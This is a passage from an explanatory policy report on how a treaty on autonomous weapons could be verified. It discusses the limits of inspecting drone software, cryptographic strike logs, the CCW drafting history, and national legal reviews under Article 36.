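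An autonomous mode may be software in a drone that the treaty otherwise allows. A government could delete it from 10,000 drones in front of inspectors and keep a copy on one memory stick. Reinstalling it would take as long as an ordinary update. The army would already have the drones, whereas to rebuild a minefield it would have to make new mines, which is the slowest part.

Inspectors could try to test what a drone is capable of, in line with the September definition, by flying it over a range, cutting its link and seeing whether it attacked a vehicle that nobody had marked. An attack would prove that the drone had this capability, but the lack of one would be much weaker evidence that it didn't, because the owner might have disabled the mode for the day or might install it later. To learn more, inspectors would have to read the code, which governments are already resisting. Before the expert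 group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate insisted that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data.

This reluctance makes military sense. An enemy that knew how a drone recognises tanks could paint its own tanks to avoid recognition, as Russian crews already try to do without seeing the code. Few of the countries that make these weapons would probably join a treaty that required full inspection, but without any inspection, members would have to trust each other to comply.

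### Strike logs and national reviews

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes checking how an armed force used its weapons instead of searching for hidden software. The force would record each attack, including what the operator saw and did. It would keep the record secret but immediately give a treaty organisation a short digital fingerprint computed from it. If somebody later questioned the attack, the force would hand over the full record, and investigators would recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the original. Changing a single frame of video would produce a different fingerprint, so the force could not edit the record afterwards without being detected.

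This protects military secrets well, since the fingerprint reveals nothing about the attack. But it only proves that a record has not changed since the army deposited it. An army could leave out an attack or make a false record at the time. Investigators would have to compare the deposits with evidence from the ground, such as an explosion for which the army had deposited nothing. In a war with thousands of drone strikes a day, they could check very few. For a drone without a radio link, they would often have only what the crew had logged before launch.

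Even an accurate log can also show little about human control, because it would record a 20-second approval like the one reported in Gaza as valid. Armies have little reason to record how carefully an officer checked a target, because such details could incriminate their own staff.

Diplomats in Geneva have gone back and forth on how much to require of autonomous weapons. An earlier draft called for the weapons' effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for them. By December 2025 that requirement was gone, and Human Rights Watch asked for it back in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). Requirements of this kind returned in the July draft, and the ICRC urged states to keep them. The final September version dropped all four terms but kept a weaker requirement that people can understand how an autonomous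 weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Without traceability, the text gives an army no clear duty to keep the records that a strike log would need.

National weapons reviews have a firmer basis because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. A review happens before the fighting, when there is time to test the software, and a lawyer could refuse to approve a mode that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The American directive requires similar reviews, even though the United States is not a party to the protocol.

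However, each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol either, told the expert group that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations. A government under attack could also finish a review very quickly, and outsiders could not judge how thorough it was.

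Software updates create a gap in legal reviews, because a drone may pass review as a semi-autonomous weapon and receive an autonomous mode a year later. Lawyers must review the drone again only if the update counts as making it a new weapon rather than as routine maintenance. France and the United States told the September meeting that the expert group had not settled how to review modified systems, so states will take up the question over the next two years of talks. Until they agree, each state can decide for itself whether an update that lets a drone choose its own targets needs a lawyer's approval.
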